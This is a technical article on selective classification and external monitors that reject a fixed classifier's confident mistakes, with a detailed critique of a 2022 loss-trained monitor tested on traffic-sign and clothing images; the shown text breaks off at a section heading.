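# Can a separately trained monitor catch a black-box classifier's confident mistakes?

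## What a monitor for a fixed classifier has to do

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes: a photograph of a road sign to "stop" or "yield", a scan to "tumour" or "no tumour". Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks. For each class the network computes a real number, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

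p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Users commonly read these numbers as probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest p_j, and that highest value is its *confidence*.

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, lets a system give no answer. A second function scores each input. If the score reaches a threshold, the system passes the prediction on. Otherwise, the case goes to a person, a backup sensor or a safe default. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. In *threshold rejection*, the system refuses every prediction whose confidence falls below a fixed value.

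Some methods train the classifier and the rejection function together. That is impossible when one organisation trains a model and another uses it, often without learning what data went into it. This situation is the starting point of *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025). The trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed, is then the *base model*, and the separate component that accepts or rejects its predictions is the *monitor*. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), changing a jointly trained rejection function requires retraining the whole model, whereas a safety team can build an external monitor later and independently. Adding rejection after training is also more common. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*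 (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) covers 76 papers on neural networks with a reject option, most of which build the rejection rule from the outputs of an already trained network.

### Two meanings of overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that for every t, a fraction t of its predictions with confidence t are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, weighted by bin size.

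"Overconfident" usually describes a model whose average confidence exceeds its accuracy, such as one that reports 0.99 and is right 93% of the time. But people also use the word for a single wrong prediction made with high confidence, which can happen even when a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022), Scholz, Hauer and colleagues explicitly widened the term to cover these cases. They claimed that no existing method rejected a black-box model's predictions using a trained representation of its weak points that could detect such errors. The term *confident error* distinguishes a single wrong prediction of this kind from overconfidence on average.

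Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated and assigns confidence 0.99 to 8,000 inputs. Then 1% of those predictions, or 80, are confident errors, and a threshold at 0.95 accepts all of them. Recalibration would not help, because the average confidence already matches the accuracy and the expected calibration error (ECE) on these inputs is zero.

Averaging hides the problem. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of one half in which everybody has cancer and another half in which 20% do. The score would then be 0.4 too low for everyone in the first half and 0.4 too high for everyone in the second.

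### Chow's rule, and what it leaves for a monitor

Whether to reject a prediction depends on how bad errors and rejections are. Let e(x) be the probability that the base model's prediction on input x is wrong. Suppose accepting a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, accepting a correct one has a loss of 0, and rejecting has a loss of c, between 0 and 1. Accepting then has an expected loss of e(x), so Chow's rule minimizes expected loss by rejecting exactly when e(x) > c. If an error is twenty times as bad as a human check, c is 1/20, and the rule rejects any input with more than a 5% probability of error.

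No rule for the same base model has a lower expected loss than this one, but applying it requires e(x), which is unknown. Threshold rejection uses the confidence s instead. For a calibrated model, the average of e(x) over all inputs with confidence s is 1 − s, so the best rule that uses only s is to reject when 1 − s > c. With c = 0.05, this gives the example's threshold of 0.95.

The difference between the two rules is the most that any monitor can gain. Chow's rule pays the smaller of e(x) and c on each input, and the threshold pays the smaller of 1 − s and c. On average over inputs, the possible saving is

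E[min(1 − s, c)] − E[min(e(x), c)].

This quantity is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, because the minimum with c is a concave function and 1 − s is the average of e(x) within each group of inputs with equal confidence. It is zero when the error probabilities within each group all lie on the same side of c. So a monitor can beat a threshold on a calibrated model's confidence only if inputs of equal confidence differ in their error rates. For a given cost c, some of those rates must also be above c and others below it.

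If each of the 8,000 inputs has a 1% probability of error, the 80 errors fall at random and no monitor can do better than chance. If instead 200 inputs have a 20% probability of error and the other 7,800 have about 0.5%, there are still about 80 errors on average and calibration is still perfect, but Chow's rule rejects the 200. With a milder split, half the inputs at 0.5% and half at 1.5%, the rule would reject nothing, because both probabilities are well below the 5% threshold.

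The variation in error probability must also show up in the features z that the monitor uses, and the monitor's designers need enough labelled examples to estimate it. The monitor can at best estimate the average error probability given z, so it can't distinguish variation that appears in none of those features from chance.

(An uncalibrated model leaves a small loophole. If its error rate rises with confidence over some range, a monitor that reads only the confidence can beat a threshold by rejecting a middle band of values. A recalibration curve that may slope downwards would achieve the same.)

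Gollakota and colleagues prove a more general version of the condition. They compare loss predictors, which are models trained to estimate a base model's loss on each input, with the estimate implied by the base model's own output. For a binary classifier that outputs probability p, with squared error as the loss, the implied estimate is p(1 − p). Their theorem links any improvement on this estimate to a failure of *multicalibration*, the requirement that a model be calibrated within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall. A loss predictor that lowers the mean squared error of the loss estimate by α identifies a weighted collection of inputs on which the base model is miscalibrated by at least α/2. Conversely, a suitably weighted miscalibration of size β yields a loss predictor that improves on the implied estimate by at least β². Finding where a model errs more than its output implies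 is therefore about as hard as auditing it for multicalibration.

With squared error, the theorem weights miscalibration at output p in proportion to |1 − 2p|. This weight is zero at p = 0.5 and close to its maximum when the model is nearly certain, so the blind spot is among uncertain predictions rather than confident errors. The proofs cover only binary labels, and they concern squared error in predicting the loss, which is different from ranking wrong predictions ahead of correct ones.

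Gollakota and colleagues trained four kinds of loss predictor on two tabular datasets, one about credit default and one about bank marketing. Each predictor received both the input and the base model's probability. The predictors did better when the base model's multicalibration was worse. A neural loss predictor gained almost nothing when the base model was a logistic regression, a random forest or a small neural network, all of which were well calibrated overall. This was true even within subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education.

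Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for the same kind of variation in large pre-trained networks. They grouped predictions by confidence, then used a decision tree to split each group into regions according to the activations of the network's penultimate layer. They fitted the tree on one part of the labelled data and measured each region's accuracy on the other. If accuracy differs between regions of equal confidence, the network has *grouping loss*. Most of the 15 vision models they tested had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, remained strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another, even after recalibration had made its confidence match its accuracy on average. They found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet validation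 images. A language model fine-tuned on five question topics had grouping loss on five unseen topics, but they found no evidence of it on the familiar ones.

The method gives only a lower bound on the variation, so a finer split could reveal more in ordinary images. Still, the result suggests that a monitor could help most under distribution shift. This would be difficult, because the decision trees that found the variation in ImageNet-R learned from labelled ImageNet-R images, which a monitor built before the shift would not have.

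### Why recalibration barely changes the order

Calibration is the standard remedy for bad confidence values, but the simplest methods do not help a threshold reject the right inputs. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a curve that never decreases and replaces each confidence with its value on the curve. Apart from ties, this keeps the inputs in the same order, so a threshold set to accept the top 90% of predictions accepts the same 90%, as Rabanser and Papernot note. Recalibration can show that the threshold should be set at a different number, which is useful in practice, but it cannot separate two inputs that already had the same confidence.

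Histogram binning can make matters worse because it replaces all confidences in a range with one value, losing their order within the range. Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, attribute binning's weak results in selective classification to this loss, because rejection benefits from a finely graded score and binning may leave only ten distinct values.

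Temperature scaling is less clear-cut. It divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced it as a one-parameter calibration method, and since the largest logit remains the largest, predictions and accuracy stay as they were. With two classes the order of the inputs also stays the same, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two logits. With three or more classes it can change. An example from Rabanser and Papernot has two inputs:

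| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −3, −3) | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| (0, −0.1, −3) | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The upper input has two rival classes at a moderate distance from the leading class. The lower input has one close rival and one remote rival. Raising the temperature gives more weight to remote classes, but the two moderate rivals together gain more than the remote rival does, so the order of the two inputs reverses. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which lowering the temperature to 0.3 reverses the order of one pair of images and raising it to 3 reverses the order of a different pair.

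Fitting moves the temperature T from 1 to some other value, and any two inputs whose confidences cross at a temperature in between swap places in the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps require finely tuned logits, since the confidences of any two inputs cross only at isolated temperatures, but that seems too strong. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration and left selective performance largely unchanged. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling mostly improved the ranking. Together, these results suggest that the effect is usually positive and usually small.

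Rescaling a classifier's logits can change its softmax confidence enough to distort comparisons with a monitor. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) shows that multiplying all logits by a positive constant, which doesn't change accuracy, can make the same softmax score look better or worse at rejection, and that no scale is the natural choice. A monitor that narrowly beats the raw confidence may therefore do so only because the logits were poorly scaled. A fairer baseline is a confidence threshold with the scale, or temperature, tuned on held-out data.

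### What the monitor has access to

Temperature scaling can reorder inputs because it uses the whole output vector, and confidence is only one number from that vector. At the lowest of three levels of access, the monitor reads only the base model's *outputs*, which are the predicted class and the probability of every class. This requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Black-box access is also enough for temperature scaling, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits by a constant that cancels in the softmax. A monitor can use the outputs to separate some inputs of equal confidence. For example, a model may be wrong more often when it predicts one class at 0.99 than when it predicts another at 0.99. However, the monitor cannot separate two inputs with identical output vectors.

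A monitor at the next level also uses the base model's inputs. Its designers run the base model on held-out labelled data, mark each prediction as right or wrong, and train the monitor to predict the mark. They still need only black-box access to the base model, but it must make enough errors on the labelled data for a pattern to emerge.

At the highest level, the monitor also receives the base model's *internal features*, the activations of its hidden layers, which black-box access does not provide. Gollakota and colleagues use almost the same hierarchy (prediction-only, input-aware and representation-aware). They observe that the base model computes its features from the input, so a sufficiently powerful monitor could in principle compute them too. In practice, monitors are often smaller than the base models and learn from fewer examples, so access to these features may help a good deal.

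A monitor with access to information outside the base model's input might find errors even if the base model makes perfect use of that input. For example, a hospital that uses a purchased X-ray classifier may also have the patient's history and a doctor's notes, which no amount of computation on the X-ray can reproduce.

More access to the classifier does not guarantee better detection. Ferreira and colleagues judge that monitors that use outputs need little computation and are easy to add, but seem to be worse at detecting model errors than at detecting unfamiliar or corrupted inputs. Monitors that use inputs without reference to the base model have trouble predicting where that particular model fails. Hidden layers contain a lot of information, but results from monitors that use them vary by dataset and layer, and there is no agreed way to choose the layer. Ferreira and colleagues also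 warn that the experimental literature is too contradictory to firmly establish which family of monitors works best.

### Measuring a monitor

In the earlier example of 8,000 predictions at confidence 0.99, suppose a monitor flags half of the 80 errors and 2% of the 7,920 correct predictions. It rejects about 198 inputs, made up of 40 errors and 158 correct predictions, so about four out of five rejections are unnecessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If each rejection counts as one unit of loss and each accepted error as twenty, accepting everything gives a total loss of 1,600, and using the monitor gives about 998. If an error were less than about five times as bad as a rejection, the monitor would increase the total loss.

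Three quantities describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts. *Selective risk* is the error rate among accepted predictions. The *remaining error rate* is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones.

| Policy | Rejected | Errors accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
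| Threshold at 0.95 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Monitor | 198 | 40 | 97.5% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Reject 198 at random | 198 | 78 | 97.5% | 1.00% | 0.98% |
| Reject half at random | 4,000 | 40 | 50% | 1.00% | 0.50% |

In the last row, rejecting half of all predictions at random lowers the remaining error rate as much as the monitor does, so that rate means little without the coverage. Selective risk is harder to improve by accident because random rejection does not change it.

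Comparisons should also hold coverage equal. In this example every confidence is exactly 0.99, so a threshold can only accept all the predictions or none. Real confidences vary between 0.95 and 1, so a user could raise the threshold until it rejected 198 inputs, as the monitor does. The monitor has to catch more errors than that stricter threshold does.

Other metrics assess how well a score ranks predictions without fixing a threshold. The *error AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong prediction as more suspect than a random correct one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance. The classifier's confidence has an error AUROC of 0.5 on the 8,000 inputs because it is the same for all of them. The monitor's is 0.74 because it flags only the wrong prediction in 49% of pairs and flags both or neither in another 50%.

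*AURC*, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. With confidence alone, the order of acceptance is arbitrary, the risk is 1% at every coverage, and AURC is 0.0100. If the system accepts the unflagged inputs first, AURC falls to about 0.0052. A perfect ranking, with every correct prediction ahead of every error, would reach 0.00005. AURC depends heavily on the base model's accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare different classifiers, but this isn't a problem when comparing monitors for the same classifier. AUROC and AURC can rank two monitors differently because AUROC treats all misordered pairs alike, while AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, which raise the selective risk at almost every coverage.

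Either metric can hide confident errors if the data include many uncertain predictions. If the example also had 2,000 inputs with a calibrated confidence of 0.70, of which 600 were errors, plain confidence would have an error AUROC of about 0.87 over all 10,000 inputs, which looks good. Nearly all of that would come from separating the 0.70 group from the 0.99 group. Among the predictions at 0.99, its AUROC would still be 0.5, and the 80 errors there would still pass.

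## The 2022 loss-trained monitor on traffic signs and clothing images

Scholz and colleagues presented their monitor in July 2022 at a workshop on AI safety in Vienna. Three of the four researchers worked at the chipmaker Infineon, and their main example was automated driving. A car should switch to a verified fallback when it cannot trust its camera's classifier, so it needs a way to judge this for each image.

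Scholz and colleagues found shortcomings in the existing tools. Neither threshold rejection nor calibration removes confident errors. Detectors of anomalous or unfamiliar inputs use only the data, so they would flag the same images for two classifiers with quite different weaknesses. Research on rejection came closest, but they objected that it mostly reported the overall fall in the error rate and rarely the confidence of the rejected predictions. A system that removes only errors made at a confidence of 0.5 is of little use, because nobody would have relied on those predictions.

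Their answer was to train a second network to recognise the images on which one particular base model does badly.

### Labels from the base model's loss

The monitor is an ordinary image classifier with two classes, "positive" (reject) and "negative" (accept). Only its training labels tie it to the base model. To make them, Scholz and colleagues set aside labelled images that the base model never trains on, because training removes errors on the training images and weak points may not show there. They run the base model on the held-out images and compute the cross-entropy loss of each prediction,

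L = −ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the base model gives to the true class. An image is positive if its loss exceeds a chosen threshold t, and negative otherwise. The second network then trains on the same images with these labels in place of the original ones. In use, the monitor sees each image first, and the images it flags never reach the base model.

The choice of t is based on two bounds on the loss. If a prediction is wrong, some other class has a probability at least as high as p_c. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p_c is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If a prediction is correct, p_c is the largest of n positive numbers that sum to 1, so it is at least 1/n and the loss is at most ln n. This upper bound is 3.76 for the traffic sign dataset, which has 43 classes, and 2.30 for the clothing dataset, which has 10.

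The measured losses fall within both bounds. The lowest loss of a wrong prediction was 0.699 on traffic signs and 0.696 on clothing, just above ln 2. The highest loss of a correct prediction was 1.757 on signs and 1.353 on clothing, well below ln n. Right and wrong predictions overlap between ln 2 and these highest values, so no loss threshold t can separate them completely. But any t below ln 2 puts every wrong prediction on the positive side, along with some correct ones.

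### How many "weak points" are correct predictions

For a correct prediction, p_c is the confidence. So for any t below ln 2, an image is labeled positive exactly when the base model gets it wrong or has confidence below e^(−t).

| Loss threshold t | Correct predictions are positive below confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 |

A user can therefore produce the labels through an interface that returns only the predicted class and its confidence, provided they have held-out images whose true classes are known.

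The monitor may learn to flag mostly images that the base model classifies correctly. Scholz and colleagues settled on a loss threshold of t = 0.1 for clothing and t = 0.005 for traffic signs. At t = 0.005, a correctly classified stop sign with a confidence of 0.99 counts as a weak point. On the clothing test set, 3,153 of 10,000 images count as weak points at t = 0.1, but the base model makes only 1,196 errors. The other 1,957 are correct predictions with a confidence below 0.905, and rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold could find all of them without any training.

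The monitor was built to catch confident errors, but these are a small minority of the positives. The published results imply that 194 errors on the clothing test set have a confidence above 0.9, about 6% of the positives. The monitor was trained on 10,000 other images from the same collection. If the proportions were similar there, its training set contained about 200 confident errors among some 3,000 other positives, and they were not labeled differently. Training treats missing a confident error as no worse than missing a correct prediction made with 0.85 confidence.

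In theory a threshold just below ln 2 would be better, since it labels the fewest correct predictions as positive. But when Scholz and colleagues tried t = 0.6, the monitor did not learn to separate the two classes properly on either dataset. They concluded that t has to be low enough to supply enough positive examples. Robotics researchers have had the same problem. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) notes that a robot's catastrophic failures are too infrequent for a classifier to learn them directly from raw sensor data. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) recommends learning from small errors, which are more common and can add up to catastrophic ones. Lowering t is similar, except that the additional examples are correct predictions made with mediocre confidence instead of small errors.

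Scarcity is probably only part of the explanation, though. The base model is wrong on 12% of the clothing images, so at least that share of test images is positive even at t = 0.6, which is not an extreme imbalance. The task itself is likely hard. A shirt that the base model mistakes for a pullover can look much like one it narrowly gets right, and at t = 0.6 the monitor has to tell them apart. At t = 0.1 it mostly has to tell difficult images from easy ones, which is easier to learn but much closer to what the base model's confidence already measures.

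*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) also raises a theoretical worry about this kind of training. Developers usually train a predictor first, then train a rejector as a binary classifier with cross-entropy loss. According to the paper, there is no known proof that this minimizes the loss that matters, which combines the penalties for accepted errors and for rejections. The paper proposes a different loss function that targets this combined loss directly and has the acceptance threshold built in.

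### Results on two datasets

The traffic signs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. Some signs are almost ten times as frequent as others, and Scholz and colleagues deliberately kept this imbalance. They shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels. The base model and the monitor both used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998, and had about 85,000 parameters each. The monitor trained on 7,840 images, a fifth of the training set.

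The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of products sold by the retailer Zalando, all greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels. Here the base model was a fully connected network with 100,000 parameters and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The monitor had 26,000 parameters and two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and it was trained on 10,000 images.

For both datasets, Scholz and colleagues used another tenth of the base model's training data to decide when to stop training the monitor and to choose the best t. They then compared the monitor with threshold rejection on each official test set, at settings that left similar remaining error rates. Without rejection, the base model misclassified 9.52% of the signs and 11.96% of the clothing images.

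| | Signs: monitor | Signs: threshold at 0.8 | Clothing: monitor | Clothing: threshold at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs rejected | 44.69% | 14.81% | 37.09% | 29.04% |
| Errors caught | 77.87% | 75.95% | 82.61% | 83.77% |
| Remaining error rate | 2.11% | 2.29% | 2.08% | 1.94% |
| Accepted and correct, share of all inputs | 53.21% | 82.87% | 60.83% | 68.98% |
| Selective risk (arithmetic) | 3.8% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
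| Share of rejections that were errors (arithmetic) | 16.6% | 48.8% | 26.6% | 34.5% |

On clothing images, the threshold is better in every row. It rejects fewer images, catches more errors and leaves a more accurate set of accepted predictions. On traffic signs, the monitor catches slightly more errors but rejects three times as many images. The additional errors it catches make up 0.18% of all inputs, or about 23 test images, while the additional rejections make up 29.88%. This is one more error caught for every 166 extra rejections. The monitor rejects 41% of the correctly classified signs, compared with 8% for the threshold.

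The remaining error rate overstates the monitor's benefit, since any rejection lowers it. Scholz and colleagues write in their abstract that the error rate improves by up to an order of magnitude. At the settings in the table, the remaining error rate falls by a factor of 4.5 on signs and 5.8 on clothing, while selective risk falls by factors of only 2.5 and 3.6.

So the monitor has learned something about where the base model goes wrong. On the clothing images, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts account for 79% of the base model's errors and 76% of the monitor's rejections. Scholz and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitor finds the base model's weak points, and at the level of whole classes it does. But a user could learn that the base model does poorly on coats from a table of accuracy by class, without training a network.

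The monitor did worse within the difficult classes. It accepted only 111 of 1,000 coats, and the base model had misclassified 32 of those, so the error rate was 28.8% among accepted coats, compared with 25.8% among all coats. The monitor also rejected 86.0% of the positives that the base model had classified correctly with mediocre confidence, but only 82.6% of the base model's errors.

On traffic signs, the monitor completely rejected three classes that were among the rarest in the dataset. A car using it would have to treat every such sign as unreadable. Confusion between different speed limits improved only a little, and the error rate for two kinds of danger sign clearly rose. Scholz and colleagues could not explain that increase, because the base model had done fairly well on both.

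Scholz and colleagues attribute the poorer trade-off on signs to the larger images and the larger number of classes. With 43 classes, a prediction can have a high loss even when its leading class is far ahead of the runner-up. The way the dataset was collected may also have contributed, since its images come from video sequences and many are near-copies showing the same physical sign from slightly different distances. They do not say whether they kept each sequence together when they set aside a fifth of the images. If they did not, the base model had already trained on near-copies of the held-out images and would have made few errors on them. The monitor would then have had few real errors to learn from, which might be why it needed a threshold as low as 0.005.

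Another possible reason is that the two networks had the same weaknesses. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* raises this doubt about any learned monitor that shares its input with a learned base model, but argues that the monitor's task can be easier. For example, recognising that a picture is too dark to judge depth is simpler than judging the depth. That makes sense for dark pictures, but is less reassuring for a sharp picture of a sign that the base model confuses with a similar one, especially when the monitor is the same kind of network and has about a quarter as many training images.

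Scholz and colleagues discuss at length whether the held-out images might have made the base model better if it had trained on them. For Fashion-MNIST, they reply that the best published error rate, 3.09%, took a network with 3.2 million parameters, so their small one could not have come close with a little more data. This is probably true, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the base model lost by not training on the held-out images. For traffic signs, they acknowledge that other researchers brought the error rate below 1% with an improved LeNet, mainly by preparing the images better and balancing the classes. That is well below the monitored system's 2.11%, and it involves no rejections. A buyer of a finished classifier cannot make that improvement, but a classifier good enough to sell would presumably make fewer errors than this base model, and so give a monitor less to learn from.

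### Confident errors and the random rejector

None of this refutes the central claim, which is about high-confidence errors. Scholz and colleagues concede in their conclusion that rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold keeps more correct predictions for the same reduction in errors. They argue, however, that a threshold misses every error made with confidence above it, while the monitor catches errors across the whole range of confidence.

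The paper's evidence is a set of cumulative curves. One shows, for each confidence level, the share of all errors made at or below that level. Another shows the share of all errors that were made at or below that level and caught by the monitor. The corresponding curve for threshold rejection goes flat at the threshold, because that method catches no errors above it. The monitor's curve keeps rising all the way to a confidence of 1, so the paper concludes that the monitor catches confident errors.

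A rejector that ignored the images and discarded 44.69% of the signs at random would pass the same test. On average it would catch 44.69% of the errors at every level of confidence, so its curve would never go flat either.

Scholz and colleagues compare the monitor with chance, but only over all predictions together. They require it to reject a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions. It does so easily, rejecting 78% of errors and 41% of correct predictions on signs, and 83% and 31% on clothing. But it could achieve this by recognising low-confidence errors well while rejecting predictions with confidence above 0.9 at random.

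Checking whether the monitor rejects a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions, among only those predictions above the threshold, would settle the question. Since there are published curves for both errors and correct predictions, a reader could make this comparison by dividing the rise in each monitor curve above 0.9 by the rise in the matching base-model curve. Scholz and colleagues do not make the comparison or give figures for this range.

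For clothing, the paper's other results show how often the monitor rejected confident correct predictions, but not how many confident errors it caught. A negative label at t = 0.1 means a correct prediction with a confidence of at least 0.905. There were 6,847 of these, and the monitor rejected 1,038, or 15.2%. To do better than random rejection in this band, it must have caught more than 15% of the roughly 194 confident errors.

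We know that it missed 208 errors in total, but not how many of those were confident ones. Two cases show how much room this leaves:

- If the monitor did no better than a coin above 0.9, it caught about 30 of the 194 confident errors. It must then have caught about 96% of the errors below 0.9.
- If it caught errors below 0.9 at the same 86% rate as correct positives, it missed about 140 there. It then missed only 68 above 0.9 and caught about 65% of the confident errors, which would be impressive.

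Both cases fit the published totals, so the table doesn't show whether the monitor finds most confident errors or has no ability to identify them.

The traffic sign results leave even more uncertainty about how many confident errors the monitor caught. About 289 test errors had a confidence above 0.8. The monitor caught more errors in total than there were below 0.8, so at least 23 of its catches must have been above that level. It also rejected at least 36% of the correct predictions above 0.8, or about 3,700 images. Randomly rejecting 36% of all predictions above 0.8 would catch about 104 of the 289 errors, compared with the minimum of 23 that can be inferred from the published totals.

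The argument that a threshold never catches these errors holds only if the threshold is fixed. The monitor rejects 44.69% of the signs, far more than the threshold at 0.8, and a user who accepts that many rejections could raise the threshold a long way. Even choosing the extra rejections at random, which can catch errors at any level of confidence without learning anything about them, works better than the monitor. Keeping the threshold at 0.8 and discarding a random 35% of the images that pass it also rejects 44.69% of the signs, but catches 84.4% of the errors on average, compared with 77.87% for the monitor. On clothing images, a threshold of 0.9 combined with discarding a random 11% of the images that pass it catches 85.6% of the errors, compared with 82.61% for the monitor.

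The monitor may still carry some information above the threshold that the confidence lacks, but the experiment was not set up to test this. A better design would apply the threshold first and give the monitor only the predictions that pass. *A3Rank* (2024) uses such a design. Its first stage rejects low-confidence inputs, and a detector then checks the rest. The detector learns from labelled failures that passed the first stage, so it does not spend capacity on cases the confidence would have caught. Accuracy on the remaining inputs then directly measures what the detector adds. A clothing monitor built this way would have had about 200 examples to learn from.

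Chance differences also matter at these sample sizes. The monitor's lead in errors caught on traffic signs depends on those 23 images, and Scholz and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs.

### Earlier monitors of the same kind

Scholz and colleagues claimed that no existing approach met several conditions at once. The base model had to be a finished black box, and the monitor had to learn a representation of that model's weak points, use it to reject predictions, and be able to detect confident errors. Researchers had met most of these conditions before 2022, in work that the paper does not cite.

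The closest precedents come from robotics. *Introspective Perception* (2016) describes a framework that learns to predict any vision system's failures directly from the sensor data. It argues, using results from a navigation task, that this works better than relying on the system's own uncertainty. *IVOA* (2019), a paper on obstacle avoidance, describes an even earlier system, a binary classifier that predicts from an input image whether a vision system will succeed or fail on it. Its developers tested it on image classification and segmentation. The design that Scholz and colleagues proposed differs only in its loss threshold.

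Other groups had built learned error detectors from the base model's outputs. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) runs a trained classifier on several transformed versions of an image and trains a predictor to estimate the probability of error from the outputs. Its stated purpose is to give the classifier a reject option.

*Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2019) addresses almost the same problem for a text classifier that a company uses through an online interface. The wrapper is a small network that takes the same text as the base model and outputs one positive number, β. Multiplying the base model's probabilities y by β gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. Its mean is always y, and a larger β concentrates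 it more tightly around y. To score a prediction, the wrapper draws samples from this distribution, averages them and computes the entropy of the average, then rejects the prediction if the entropy is high.

The wrapper was tested on sentiment classifiers trained on one kind of review and applied to another. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews was right on 77.1% of film reviews. Accuracy on the remaining predictions rose to 82.4% after the wrapper rejected 10% of them, and to 93.6% after it rejected 30%. In all four dataset pairings tested, the wrapper did better than rejection based on the entropy of the base model's own output at the same rejection rate. With two classes, entropy ranks predictions in the same order as confidence, so the wrapper also beat a confidence threshold at equal coverage, which the 2022 monitor did not do.

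The result should be discounted somewhat, because part of the wrapper's advantage comes from better data. It trained on labelled reviews from the new domain, which the base model had never seen. The distribution also has mean y whatever β is, so the average of many samples approaches y, and the entropy of that average approaches the baseline that the wrapper is meant to beat. By the published formulas, any advantage can therefore come only from averaging a limited number of samples. Mena and colleagues do not report confident errors separately, so they leave open the same question as Scholz and colleagues.

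Another method learns a model's weak points in a form that people can read. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe this method, the "uncertainty wrapper", which their group at a Fraunhofer institute had been developing for several years. It treats the base model as a black box and fits a decision tree to the model's record of right and wrong outcomes. The tree splits on conditions that affect image quality, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to a pedestrian, rather than on the raw image. Separate sensors measure some of these conditions. Each leaf is a set of conditions with its own error rate, which the developers estimate on fresh data and can report as an upper bound at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

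This gives the wrapper access to information that the base model lacks, and a safety engineer can see why it rates a prediction as uncertain. But somebody has to think of the relevant conditions in advance. The tree's hard splits also make the uncertainty jump, so a pedestrian at 15.1 metres may get a very different value from one at 14.9 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements for the tree on simulated driving scenes. Random forests looked the most promising, but every replacement was harder to interpret and slower to run.

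Risk Advisor and ConfidNet, which later sections discuss, also predate the paper. Risk Advisor trains an error predictor for black-box classifiers, and ConfidNet uses internal features to predict p_c, the probability of the true class. The 2022 labels are in effect ConfidNet's target thresholded at e^(−t). Scholz and colleagues did cite Trust Score, which uses distances to training examples, but set it aside because the Trust Score paper had found little or no benefit on higher-dimensional data.

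The gap was therefore much narrower than Scholz and colleagues claimed. Trained monitors that reject the predictions of a fixed black box already existed, and at least one had beaten a confidence threshold. Their paper added the loss-based label and the requirement that a monitor show results over the whole range of confidence. The requirement is more valuable than the label, though their experiments do not fully meet it.

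A few months later, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gave independent support to their decision to target the base model's own errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. It argues that developers should judge monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. Its experiments show that a monitor can be very good at spotting unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors on that task does not identify the best one for catching errors.

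There seems to be no published replication of the loss-trained monitor or test of it on larger networks. A Daniel Scholz at Infineon, presumably the same person, is the first author of a white paper on a related problem. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) monitor a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. They do not cite the 2022 method. They use four detectors of unfamiliar inputs, an approach the 2022 paper criticised for ignoring the model, and test them on sensor data with added noise, bias and other faults. No single detector handled every kind of fault. When the sensor readings had a constant bias at the most severe level tested, the best detector flagged about 65% of the samples. They recommend combining such detectors with other checks on the system.

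## Detectors that see only the classifier's outputs

A confidence threshold uses only the largest of the base model's class probabilities. The model already outputs the others, so an obvious first attempt at a better monitor is to use all of them. This doesn't require the second network that Scholz and colleagues trained, and the simplest version needs no training.

### Squaring the probabilities

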